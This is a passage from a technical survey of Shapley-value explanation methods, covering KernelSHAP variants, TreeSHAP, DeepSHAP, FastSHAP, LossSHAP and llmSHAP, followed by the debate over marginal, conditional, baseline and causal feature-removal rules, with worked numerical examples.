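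*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) gave the first full explanation of why paired sampling works so well. It adds terms for interactions between features to the regression, then splits each interaction's coefficient equally among the features involved. The paper proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same scores as a regression with a term for every pair of features. For 100 features, that regression would have 5,050 coefficients, while paired sampling gets the same scores with 100. Two pairs of coalitions gave exact scores in the example because it has no interactions among more than two features.

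### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter published in 2025, makes better use of a limited number of evaluations than sampling in proportion to the kernel. It gives every coalition size the same chance of being drawn. With ten features, 39% of KernelSHAP's draws contain one feature or nine, compared with 22% under Leverage SHAP. The method corrects for the different sampling by dividing each coalition's kernel weight by the coalition's probability of selection, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. For a fixed accuracy, the number of coalitions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This guarantee applies to how close the regression comes to the best possible fit, not to the accuracy of each feature's score.

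Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use additivity to allow a more flexible fit. They train a set of decision trees, f, to predict v(S) from the coalition S. The Shapley values of f are quick to compute exactly. Since

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f),$$

only the scores of the remainder v − f have to come from random sampling, and the remainder is small if the trees fit well. Fitting the trees on one part of the sample and estimating the remainder on another keeps the result unbiased.

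Across eight data sets, their method's error was up to 11 times lower than the error from sampling random orders, up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP did better.

In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that most of these estimators have the same formula for the main part of their error. This error depends on how they sample coalitions and on the simpler function they use to approximate the game, even when that function is only implicit. The paper's estimator, EASE, is designed to minimize this error. It uses a first batch of samples to decide how to draw a second, then chooses the approximating function that gives the smallest estimated error. In their tests, EASE was more accurate than existing estimators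 for the same number of evaluations.

The number of features also affects which method converges fastest. Chen and colleagues compared older estimators on data sets with 10, 79 and 280 features. KernelSHAP with paired sampling converged fastest on the two smaller ones. On the largest, the 2013 version of IME was among the fastest, probably because it spends few samples on features that hardly matter. *shapiq*, by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, provides exact values for 2,042 benchmark games to make such comparisons easier.

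### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, sampling is unnecessary. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and sends each case down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP uses this structure to calculate exact Shapley values quickly. Its path-dependent version also uses the tree to define the game. To find v(S), it applies these rules from the top of the tree:

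1. If the test uses a feature in S, follow the branch that the case takes.
2. If the test uses an absent feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighted by the share of training cases that took each branch.
3. At a leaf, return the leaf's output.

Model A, "x1 OR x2", can be written as a tree that tests x1 first. In the two-feature population, 60% of cases have x1 = 1 and go straight to a leaf with output 1. The other 40% are then tested on x2. Of those, 30% reach an output of 1 and 70% reach an output of 0.

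Take the case (0, 1), for which the model returns 1. With no features known, the rules give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. If only x1 is known, the case goes to the test of x2, where the average output is 0.30. If only x2 is known, both branches lead to an output of 1. So x1 scores

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.30-0.72)+(1-1)\big] = -0.21,$$

and x2 scores

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.72)+(1-0.30)\big] = 0.49.$$

They add up to 0.28, the difference between the output and the average.

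Applying these rules to every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this by working through the leaves one at a time. By additivity, a feature's score for the whole tree is the sum of its scores for the individual leaves. For each leaf, only the features tested on the path to it matter, because all others are null players.

The leaf with x1 = 1 contributes 0.6 when x1 is unknown and nothing when x1 is known to be 0, so x1 scores −0.6 for this leaf. The leaf with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 contributes 0.12 when neither feature is known, 0.30 when only x1 is known, 0.40 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. For this leaf, x1 scores 0.39 and x2 scores 0.49. Adding the scores across leaves again gives −0.21 for x1 and 0.49 for x2.

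TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each coalition size instead of listing the coalitions. This works because a leaf's contribution is a product with one factor for each feature on its path, and the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size. The running time is proportional to LH² for a tree with L leaves and depth H, so a tree with 64 leaves and a depth of 6 takes a small multiple of 2,304 steps, however many features the data set has. Random forests and boosted trees average or add the outputs of many trees, so TreeSHAP combines the scores for each tree in the same way.

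### TreeSHAP with background data

The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses marginal removal. For each background row, it calculates the Shapley values that result from filling in absent features from that row. It then averages these values over the rows.

This calculation is simple because of how a mixed input reaches a leaf. Suppose that a features on the path pass their tests only with the case's values, and b features pass only with the background row's values. The input then reaches the leaf exactly when all of the a features are present and all of the b features are absent. If the leaf's output is c, each of the a features scores

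$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!},$$

and each of the b features scores

$$-c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

These are the probabilities that the feature joins just when it completes or breaks the path. The total time is proportional to the tree's size times the number of background rows.

For the case (0, 1), a background row of (1, 0) gives −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, and a row of (0, 0) gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. The other two kinds of row give zero to both features. Weighting the (1, 0) scores by 12% and the (0, 0) scores by 28% gives totals of −0.06 for x1 and 0.34 for x2, instead of −0.21 and 0.49.

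The two versions give different values when only x1 is known. The path-dependent rules use the share of cases with x2 = 1 among those with x1 = 0 (30%), while marginal removal uses the share of cases with x2 = 1 in the whole population (60%).

In this tree, the path-dependent rules happen to give the same values as conditional removal. A tree that tests x2 first computes the same function, but its path-dependent scores are different:

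| Scores of x1, x2 for the case (0, 1) | Tree tests x1 first | Tree tests x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | −0.21, 0.49 | −0.06, 0.34 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | −0.06, 0.34 | −0.06, 0.34 |
| Exact conditional removal | −0.21, 0.49 | −0.21, 0.49 |

If the tree tests x2 first, it outputs 1 for 60% of cases without testing x1. Knowing x1 can't change how the method handles those cases, so the correlation between x1 and x2 has no effect on the scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore uses some correlations and misses others, depending on the order in which the tree tests the features.

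The same problem affects features that make no difference to the output. Model B returns x1. If its tree tests only x1, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x1 a score of 0.40 and x2 a score of 0 for the case (1, 1). If the tree instead tests x2 first and then x1 on both branches, the output is still always x1, but the value of x2 alone rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The scores become 0.30 for x1 and 0.10 for x2. Random forests can produce such trees because they limit which features are available at each test.

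The four axioms hold for the path-dependent game in all of these examples, but the game depends on how the tree is built as well as on what it computes. Chen and colleagues describe the path-dependent method as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values with no random variation. Interventional TreeSHAP has neither bias nor random variation for the background rows it uses, which they find remarkable for a model as flexible as a set of trees.

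### Linear models, neural networks and learned estimators

For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, LinearSHAP uses the formula φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already given for IME. Lundberg and Lee derived it by assuming that the features are independent. If they are not, the scores are still the exact Shapley values under marginal removal and satisfy all the axioms for that game, but they may differ from the Shapley values under conditional removal. The SHAP paper also sets the starting value φ₀ to the model's intercept, but φ₀ and the scores add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction.

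One variant for correlated features calculates conditional Shapley values by assuming that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. If they don't, the formula uses the wrong averages for absent features. Exact scores would still satisfy the axioms, but for a game that does not describe the data. In practice, the method estimates part of the formula by sampling, which adds random error.

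DeepSHAP, called Deep SHAP in the 2017 paper, assumes that a neural network's Shapley values can be built up from those of its components. It takes little more time than a forward and backward pass through the network for each background row. When the assumption fails, DeepSHAP still satisfies efficiency because it preserves the total at every layer, but it may violate symmetry. In the product of three features, for example, one feature received half the credit and the others a quarter each.

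FastSHAP trains a second neural network to produce the scores directly. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted error over many predictions, so a perfect network would return exact Shapley values. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes a single run of the network. This suits image models, for which thousands of model runs per explanation would be too slow.

A real network makes errors, so its scores may not add up to the required total. FastSHAP corrects this by splitting any shortfall or excess equally among the features. Chen and colleagues note that this correction brings the scores closer to the true Shapley values overall, but it can make individual scores worse. In the three-feature example, suppose the network returns 6, 2.5 and 0 instead of 7, 3 and 0. The shortfall is 1.5, so the corrected scores are 6.5, 3 and 0.5. Efficiency now holds, but the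 feature that the model ignores has a score of 0.5 instead of 0. The correction also does not restore symmetry if the network's errors differ between two interchangeable features.

### LossSHAP

All the methods so far divide a model's output. LossSHAP divides its error on one case, and so requires the correct answer, y. If ℓ measures the error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and y, the game is

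$$v(S) = -\ell\big(E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S],\, y\big).$$

The minus sign gives a positive score to features that reduce the error. For model A and the case (1, 1), the two features each add 0.14 to the output, together raising it from an average of 0.72 to 1. If the correct answer is 1, the squared error falls from 0.078 to 0, and each feature scores 0.039. If the correct answer is 0, the error rises from 0.518 to 1, and each scores −0.241. The LossSHAP scores differ because they depend on whether the features move the output toward the correct answer.

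Covert and Lee adapted KernelSHAP to average the games for individual predictions over a whole data set, which gives SAGE's global scores. The Shapley axioms still apply, and the scores add up to the reduction in error.

### Language models and llmSHAP

All these methods assume that a coalition has one fixed value. A large language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold despite this randomness. In its experiments, the features are a patient's symptoms, and the prompt asks for the most likely disease. A coalition's value is the similarity in meaning between the model's answer given only the coalition's symptoms and its answer given the full list.

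They compare four implementations:

- The standard version asks the model again every time the formula needs a coalition's value.
- The cached version asks once for each coalition and stores the answer.
- The sliding window calculates Shapley values within a few neighbouring features at a time, with all the others present, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it.
- Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the full prompt.

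| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

They do not test additivity, because their application never combines games.

The standard version loses the efficiency property because the proof of that property relies on coalition values cancelling. The calculation adds a coalition's value when a feature joins to form it and subtracts that value when the next feature joins. If the two values come from separate answers and differ, they don't cancel. The error in the total averages out to zero over many runs, but any one explanation can have the wrong total. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the error without removing it.

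The two "yes" entries for the standard version are weaker than they look, because Naudot and colleagues apply both axioms to the values they measure. For example, a feature's score is zero if adding it never changes the measured value. But random variation between answers can change that value even if the feature has no effect on the model, so an irrelevant symptom can get a non-zero score without violating the axiom.

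Caching restores all three axioms by fixing one value for each coalition. The stored answers still contain random variation, so an irrelevant symptom can still get a non-zero score, and a new set of answers would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make the model look more predictable than it is.

For the sliding window, they give a counterexample with four features, a to d, and windows of two. The coalitions {a,b} and {b,c} are worth 1, all four features together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Their algorithm gives the features 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2. Features a and c are interchangeable but get different scores. (The paper prints lower scores because its calculation leaves out the features outside each window, but both axioms fail either way.)

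The versions with weaker guarantees need far fewer answers from the model. For ten features, the standard version needs 10,240 answers and the cached version 1,024. A sliding window of three needs at most 64 if it reuses answers within each window. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini on four to ten symptoms, the cached scores agreed most consistently with the standard ones, followed by the sliding-window scores and then leave-one-out. The standard scores also varied randomly, so these comparisons measure agreement with a noisy reference.

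## 2019 to 2026: the dispute over how to remove a feature

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, but their KernelSHAP software used marginal removal as an approximation. In 2019, researchers who noticed the mismatch accepted the Shapley formula and disagreed only about which game to apply it to. Some wanted to change the software to match the definition, while others thought the software was right and the definition wrong.

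### Three rules, three sets of scores

Write x for the case to explain, X for a random case from the data, b for a fixed reference input, and $\bar S$ for the features outside S. The three main removal rules are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})\\
\text{Marginal:}\quad & v(S) = E\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big]\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
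\end{aligned}$$

Baseline removal replaces the removed features' values with those from the reference input and runs the model on the result. Marginal removal takes the replacement values from random rows of data and averages the model's outputs. Conditional removal averages the outputs only over cases that have the same values for the features that were kept. Papers also call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold".

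Model B from the two-feature example returns x1 and ignores x2. For the case (1, 1), the three rules give:

| Rule | v(∅) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only in the value of the coalition containing x2 alone. Under conditional removal, x2 adds 0.20 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.10.

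Marginal scores are averages of baseline scores, as in interventional TreeSHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional removal give the same scores when the features are independent. They also show that baseline removal is a limiting case of conditional removal on an invented population where each feature independently takes its baseline value almost all the time.

### Why an ignored feature can get credit

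All three rows of scores satisfy efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. Yet conditional removal gives a quarter of the credit to a feature that model B doesn't use, which appears to violate the null player axiom.

The axiom applies to the game v, but the objection is about the model f. In the conditional game, x2 is not a null player, because learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.60 to 0.80. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a more extreme example. Their model also returns x1, but the two features are always equal, and each has a 50% chance of being 1. Conditional removal then gives both features 0.25 for the case (1, 1). They point out that the Shapley value satisfies the axiom for the game, but that people who ask for an explanation care about the model.

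Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst includes as players. For model B, x1 scores 0.40 if x2 is not a player. Including x2 lowers that score to 0.30, although the model and its prediction stay the same. Including k exact copies of x1 instead would lower it to 0.40/(k + 1), since whichever of the identical features joins first gets all the credit.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, as a fifth player. Conditional removal gave it credit and made the other features look less important, while marginal removal gave it zero.

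### Axioms for models

Sundararajan and Najmi responded by restating the axioms as requirements on f:

- Dummy: a feature scores zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), or to f(x) minus the average output if the rule uses averages.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of the scores for each.
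- Symmetry: if swapping the values of two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the case and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal.
- Affine scale invariance: a change of units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising its value in the case never lowers its score.

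| Requirement | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the players stay the same |
| Symmetry | Yes | Only if the data are symmetric too | Only if the data are symmetric too |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No |

Their example for demand monotonicity is the model 100x + y, where (x, y) is equally often (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under conditional removal, y scores 16.1 in the case (1, 0) but −7.9 in the case (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output but lowers y's score, because x is always 1 when y is 0, and x has a far larger effect on the output.

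The table marks conditional removal as satisfying linearity, although the paper reports that it fails. The paper's example explains y² with y as the only player, x with x as the only player, and then y² + x with both. For the case (5, 5), which is very rare in the example's data, y scores 22.5 in the first game and 0 in the second, but 13.25 in the third, where linearity requires 22.5. If both features are players in all three games, y scores 11.25 and 2 in the first two, which add up to its 13.25 in the third. The conditional expectation of a sum is always the sum of the conditional expectations, so the failure comes from changing the players.

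The symmetry failure also affects marginal removal. For example, the model x + y treats its two features identically. If the features are independent and always 1 or 2, with x equal to 2 in 90% of cases and y equal to 2 in half of them, then in the case (2, 2) x scores 0.1 and y scores 0.5. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because the scores explain why the output differs from the average, and an unusual value contributes more to that difference than a common one.

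Marginal removal also violates strong monotonicity when that axiom is restated for models. Sundararajan and Najmi compare √x + y with x + y, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The second model responds more strongly to x at every point. But at x = 2 the score of x falls from 0.03 to 0, because √2 is slightly above the average of √x, while 2 is exactly the average of x.

They tested conditional removal on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three of the features, but conditional removal also gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while baseline removal gave them zero. The test also exposed a problem with unique values. If only one patient in the data has a particular value for a feature, that value identifies the patient. If all ten of a patient's values are unique, whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, so the ten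 scores are equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would be enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values, not just identical ones, avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

### The uniqueness of baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the combination of baseline removal with the Shapley formula, which they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies their requirements, apart from some technical conditions. The proof converts the explanation of a model into a problem of sharing costs:

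1. Shift each feature so that its baseline value is 0, and reverse its sign if the case lies below the baseline. By affine scale invariance, the scores don't change.
2. Add a steep linear function to f, so that the sum never falls when a feature rises. The model f is then the difference between two functions that never fall. By linearity, its scores are the differences between their scores.
3. Treat each of these functions as a total cost that depends on how much each player demands. A 1999 theorem by the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin shows that only one way of sharing such costs meets the requirements, and it corresponds to Baseline Shapley.

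The paper's final statement of the result omits efficiency, but the 1999 theorem does not hold without it, because a rule that always gives every feature zero would satisfy all the other requirements.

Demand monotonicity is needed to exclude a rival method called Integrated Gradients. It moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values together, in a straight line, and credits each feature with the change it causes along the way. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two inputs and the baseline is (0, 0). For the case (0.5, 1), x1 is the smaller input throughout, so Integrated Gradients gives it all of the output, 0.5. For the case (5, 1), x2 is the smaller one and takes everything. Raising x1 has reduced its score from 0.5 to 0. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally in both cases, so x1 rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for the case (5, 1), but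 its own formula gives 0.5 and 0.5, since each input alone is worth 0.)

Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, which replaces demand monotonicity with the requirement that scores be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which requirement one finds more convincing.

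The uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley is closer to what users want than Shapley's own, because its conditions concern the model. But it assumes the baseline has already been chosen. For model B, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) would reduce the score of x1 from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi think being able to choose the baseline can be useful. For someone refused a loan, a baseline with the applicant's age limits the explanation to things the applicant could change. They concede that sometimes no baseline stands out, and suggest averaging over random ones, which is marginal removal.

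*Explaining Risks* (Dangxing Chen, 2025) uses baseline removal for financial models because it preserves the model-level axioms, but shows that linearity must be dropped when the quantity to divide is risk. Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have a standard deviation of 10%. A model that outputs only the first asset's return has scores of 10 and 0, and one that outputs only the second's has 0 and 10. Linearity would give the combined portfolio scores of 10 and 10. These add up to 20, but the portfolio's standard deviation is only 14.1% because the assets partly offset each other, so efficiency would fail. The Shapley value still satisfies additivity for games here and gives each asset 7.07.

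### The causal argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues start from the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it, which is central to Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In the two-feature population, observing that x2 = 1 is evidence that x1 = 1, but setting x2 to 1 in the computer's memory after the data have arrived does not change x1.

They therefore distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the real world, features may cause one another in ways nobody knows. Inside the computer the causal structure is simple, since the inputs cause the output and have no effect on each other. Write "do" for setting inputs by hand. The expected output after setting the inputs in S is

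$$E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal removal. The absent inputs keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlation with the inputs in S. On this view, the SHAP software had been calculating the right thing all along, and attempts to "improve" it with better conditional expectations were a mistake.

The experiments add little to the argument because they used the LinearSHAP formula, which gives the marginal scores, as the ground truth. Marginal scores came closer to it than conditional ones across 1,000 runs with random linear models, but no method based on conditional removal could have come closer than the marginal scores.

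### The case for conditional removal

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the opposite view and rebuilt KernelSHAP to use conditional removal. Because the data rarely contain enough cases with the same known values to average over, they tried several solutions. One assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another gives more weight to training cases whose known features resemble those of the case being explained. The best method in their hardest test combined the two, using similar cases for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

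That test had ten features with skewed distributions and a model made of boosted decision trees. The average error per score was 1.182 for the original KernelSHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for the combined method. These figures have the same weakness as Janzing's, in reverse, because Aas and colleagues defined the true scores as the conditional ones. Most of the 1.182 may be the difference between the two games. Aas and colleagues also call the null player axiom a natural requirement, because it would be "very odd" to give a non-zero score to a feature that has no influence on the prediction, but conditional removal gives such a feature a non-zero score in model B.

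The choice matters in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default based on 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the original KernelSHAP.

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Combining one person's height with another's weight, for example, may produce a body that doesn't exist, and the model's output for it may be meaningless because the training data contained nothing similar. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that filling in a handwritten digit's missing pixels from other images produces overlapping fragments of several digits.

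Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which neither removal rule defined the right answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In an ordinary case, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden number, which was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest scores.

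With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at very low noise and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal erred because it sometimes fills in features from a background case with the opposite hidden number. The features of the resulting input then disagree, and the model flags it as an outlier even when the coalition contains none of the five unusual features.

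This is better evidence than the error figures of Aas or Janzing, because the test could have favored either side. A defender of marginal removal could still reply that the scores describe the model correctly. The model does respond that way to mixed inputs, and Frye and colleagues based their standard for a correct explanation on how they generated the data, not on the model.

They also clarify what conditional scores measure when a model outputs the true probability of a label given all the features. In that case, v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S, so the scores describe how informative each feature is about the label, not how the model uses it. To check this, they predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs and retrained the model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions. Averaged over the data, the conditional scores of the original model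 agreed with the scores from retraining.

Two proposed methods estimate conditional removal for larger problems. One trains a generative model to fill in the absent features with plausible values. The other trains a separate model to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs, which is faster and more stable but less flexible.

### Models that hide what they use

Marginal removal uses the model's outputs for impossible inputs, so it can give a feature different scores in two models that agree on every real case. In Janzing's example, x1 and x2 are always equal, so a model that returns x1 agrees with one that returns x2 on every real case. For the case (1, 1), marginal removal gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and all of it to x2 in the second. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.25 in both models.

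A developer could use this to conceal discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed.

Frye and colleagues argue that the zero score for sex hides a remaining bias, because the network can infer sex from other features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees a conditional score above zero for sex will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both concerns are reasonable. An auditor can't tell from such a conditional score whether the model infers sex or uses a legitimate feature correlated with it.

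Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated a more serious attack in 2020. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), their models relied entirely on sensitive features such as race for real cases and behaved differently only on unrealistic inputs. Marginal removal uses many such inputs, so the sensitive features could receive no credit. The scores would mislead even someone who only wants to know what the model does with its inputs, because they describe behaviour that no real person will encounter.

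The same weakness can distort scores by accident. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to predict "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. If removing a pixel means making it black, the explanation for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

Exact conditional removal avoids these problems because it averages only over real cases, but estimates of it may still have them. The similarity method of Aas and colleagues, for example, still puts the known values into other people's rows, though it gives most weight to rows that already have similar values.

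### Does the purpose decide?

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal removal, which is "true to the model", for explaining how a particular model reaches its outputs, and conditional removal, which is "true to the data", for using the model to learn about the world. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

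The first uses a model that predicts whether borrowers on a lending site will default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by score, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This was almost guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form to change, provided that each can change without affecting the others.

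The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did at every position in the ranking, because they give some credit to the ignored genes, some of which are among the 40.

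The gene experiment also gives a reason not to use conditional removal. Chen and colleagues fitted a second model, the Elastic Net, which spreads coefficients across correlated genes. Marginal scores for this model found the genes about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even a researcher who cares only about the data may do better to choose a suitable model and explain it with marginal removal.

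Treating each purpose as a separate question resolves much of the dispute, because the two camps were often answering different questions. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model discriminates, because either rule can give a misleading answer. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies at least report which rule they used.

### Causal and do-Shapley values

Neither rule accounts for which features cause which. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose a coalition contains only education. Marginal removal fills in seniority as if education had no effect on it, although a degree can lead to promotion. Conditional removal lets education change seniority, but it also changes the distribution of ages,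 even though education doesn't affect age.

A third option is to imagine an intervention on the person instead of on the program's inputs. The value of a coalition is then

$$v(S) = E\big[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,\big],$$

where Y is the model's output or the real outcome, and features outside S respond if the features in S affect them. Heskes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, used this idea to explain a model's predictions. Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats the two as names for the same quantity. The notation is the same as Janzing's, but Janzing and colleagues apply "do" to the numbers inside the computer and so need no knowledge of how the real features are related.

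Suppose that in Model B, x2 causes x1 and nothing else connects them. Setting x2 to 1 then raises the chance that x1 = 1 from 60% to 80%, so x2 alone is worth 0.80. If x1 causes x2 instead, the data are the same, but setting x2 has no effect on x1, so x2 alone is worth 0.60.

| Scores of x1, x2 in model B for (1, 1) | If x1 causes x2 | If x2 causes x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.40, 0 | 0.40, 0 |
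| Conditional | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| Causal or do-Shapley | 0.40, 0 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| Asymmetric | 0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The last row is for asymmetric Shapley values, which keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. They are random-order values of the kind Weber described, so they give up symmetry. They give more credit to root causes than do-Shapley values do. Both methods can give a positive score to a feature the model ignores, but only if that feature affects one the model uses. Parafita and colleagues prove that a variable with no causal path to the output has a do-Shapley value of zero, which amounts to a dummy axiom for causes.

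The scores are hard to estimate because most data sets contain no interventions. For each coalition, Jung and colleagues derived a formula that expresses the effect of the intervention in terms of ordinary, observed data, then trained models to estimate the terms in it. With n features there can be 2ⁿ such formulas. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a single model of the whole causal system. The user supplies a diagram of which variables affect which, and the system learns to produce each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. To find v(S), it repeats these steps:

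1. Draw random noise for every variable.
2. Work through the variables from causes to effects. Give each variable in S its value from the case, and calculate the others from their causes and noise.
3. Record the value of Y.

The average of the recorded values estimates v(S). This estimate is correct if the diagram is right, the trained system reproduces the distribution of the data, and observed data can in principle determine the effect. In 30 repetitions on artificial data with known answers, systems that fitted the data better gave more accurate scores, while a purely linear system did badly.

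Parafita and colleagues save further time by skipping coalitions whose values they can infer. If A affects Y only through B, then once B is fixed, also fixing A doesn't change Y, so the coalitions {A, B} and {B} have the same value. In tests on random diagrams, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition from scratch, and twice as fast as only storing values for reuse. The saving was smaller in a single run with 100 variables and 1,000 random orders, which took 21 minutes instead of 26. There is no saving if every variable affects Y directly.

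When Y is a real outcome, such as a person's actual salary, the scores add up only to the part of its difference from the average that the known variables predict. Parafita and colleagues show that the remaining noise can be treated as an extra player if it is simply added to Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and one of the features. The noise's score is then the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and the other scores stay the same.

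All of this depends on the causal diagram, which users have to get from experts, experiments or algorithms that estimate it from data. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the diagram. For model B, drawing the arrow between x1 and x2 in the wrong direction moves a quarter of the credit from one feature to the other.

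## 2020: SAGE and SPVIM, and the variance shares that preceded them

Most of the dispute over removal rules concerned local scores. Global scores also need a removal rule, but they divide a quantity measured over a whole population, such as the variance of a model's output or its average error. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) object that, with so many possible value functions, analysts have no systematic way to draw conclusions from the scores. Statisticians were dividing global quantities this way by 1980, at first without connecting the method to the Shapley value.

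### Shapley Net Effects

A linear regression's R² is the share of the target's variation that the regression explains. Researchers often want to divide R² among the features. If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's share is what it explains alone, and the shares add up to the total. Correlated features explain some of the same variation, so the amounts they explain separately don't add up to what they explain together.

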